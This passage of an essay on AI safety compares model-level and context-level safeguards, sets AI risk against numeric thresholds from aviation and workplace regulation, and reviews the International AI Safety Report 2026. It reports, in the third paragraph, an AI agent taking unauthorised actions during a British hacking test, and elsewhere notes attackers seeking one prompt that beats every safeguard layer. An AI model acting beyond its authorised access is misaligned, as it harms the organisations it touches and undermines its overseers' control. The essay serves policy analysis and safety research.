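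*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar divide between professions. Traditional safety engineers judge a system under the conditions in which it operates, such as particular roads, speed limits and weather for a self-driving car. People who work on the safety of frontier models mostly study the model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

Cullen (2024) replied within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreeing that many protections belong outside the model but arguing that some interventions make sense at the level of the model itself, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded the clearest cases, including sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them and whatever happens next,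 so a model needs no context to refuse.

Two developments since 2024 strengthen the reply. The essay plays down the danger of biological weapons, arguing that the information is already online and the laboratory work is the hard part. But in the British experiment on virus protocols, novices with a model did considerably better than novices with only the internet. Agents also now cause harm on their own. In the British hacking test that went wrong, Mythos 5 took nearly all the unauthorised actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same open connection, so the difference probably came largely from the models. The essay deals mainly with misuse and says that its argument applies less strongly to other failures.

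The answer differs from one harm to another, depending on what the model can know.

| Harm | Can the model tell from what it sees? | Where a defence can work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual images of children | Yes | The model, its training data and its filters |
| Phishing emails | Rarely | Email scanners, monitoring of accounts |
| Help with a biological weapon | Sometimes | The model, its classifiers, controls on laboratory materials |
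| An agent's break-in at a real company | Often, if it heeds the signs | The model, its permissions, its network connection |

### How much risk other fields accept

If some failures will always remain, the practical question is how many are too many. Regulators in other fields have set numerical thresholds. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect the maker of an airliner to show that a system failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, meaning about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above one in 10,000 for members of the public. Below about one in a million, it considers the risk broadly acceptable. Between those levels, an employer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly out of proportion to their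 benefit.

Engineers calculate the aviation figure from the failure rates of parts and how the parts are arranged, because checking it in flight would take about three billion hours without a disaster. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Timm and colleagues have this sort of design in mind when they compare layered AI safeguards to an aircraft that can land on one engine. The comparison is a good reason to layer safeguards but a poor basis for calculating how often they will all fail, because an attacker looks for the one prompt that gets past every layer, whereas engines don't usually fail because someone is trying to stop them both.

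A closer parallel is the burglary-resistant safe. American testers attack a safe with ordinary tools and rate it by how long it holds, typically 15 or 30 minutes of working time. The rating is based on the assumption that a burglar will eventually get in, so a sensible buyer adds an alarm that brings someone before that time is up. AI safeguards could similarly be rated by the hours of expert effort needed to break them, with account monitoring as the alarm. The parallel doesn't hold once an attack is finished, because an attack on an AI model, unlike an opened safe, can be copied and posted online.

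AI developers have started to adopt some of these practices. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can accumulate. Ten releases that each raised the total risk by 5% would raise it by 63% overall, even if each increase looked negligible compared with the previous release. The report also finds no established way for anyone to check, before a model is released, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

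It also points out that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet measurable reliability thresholds, while computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. If a regulator set a limit of one serious failure in a billion uses, no developer could currently show that its system met the limit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that "no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable". It finds that attacks have become harder and that layered safeguards protect better than any single measure, but that progress on worst-case behaviour has been slow. These findings rest on evidence published before December 2025, so they don't cover the two models that withstood the common set of attacks in July 2026.

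Most of the report's explanations fit one of the three senses of "structural", though the report doesn't sort them that way. The gaps it describes in scientific understanding are limits of method, and the market failures are limits of incentives. It comes closest to describing a limit of principle when it says there are "fundamental limitations" to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard open-weight models, which others can download and change. The report predicts that some incidents will get past every safeguard, so it includes a section on helping society absorb them, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure and preparing institutions to respond to new threats.
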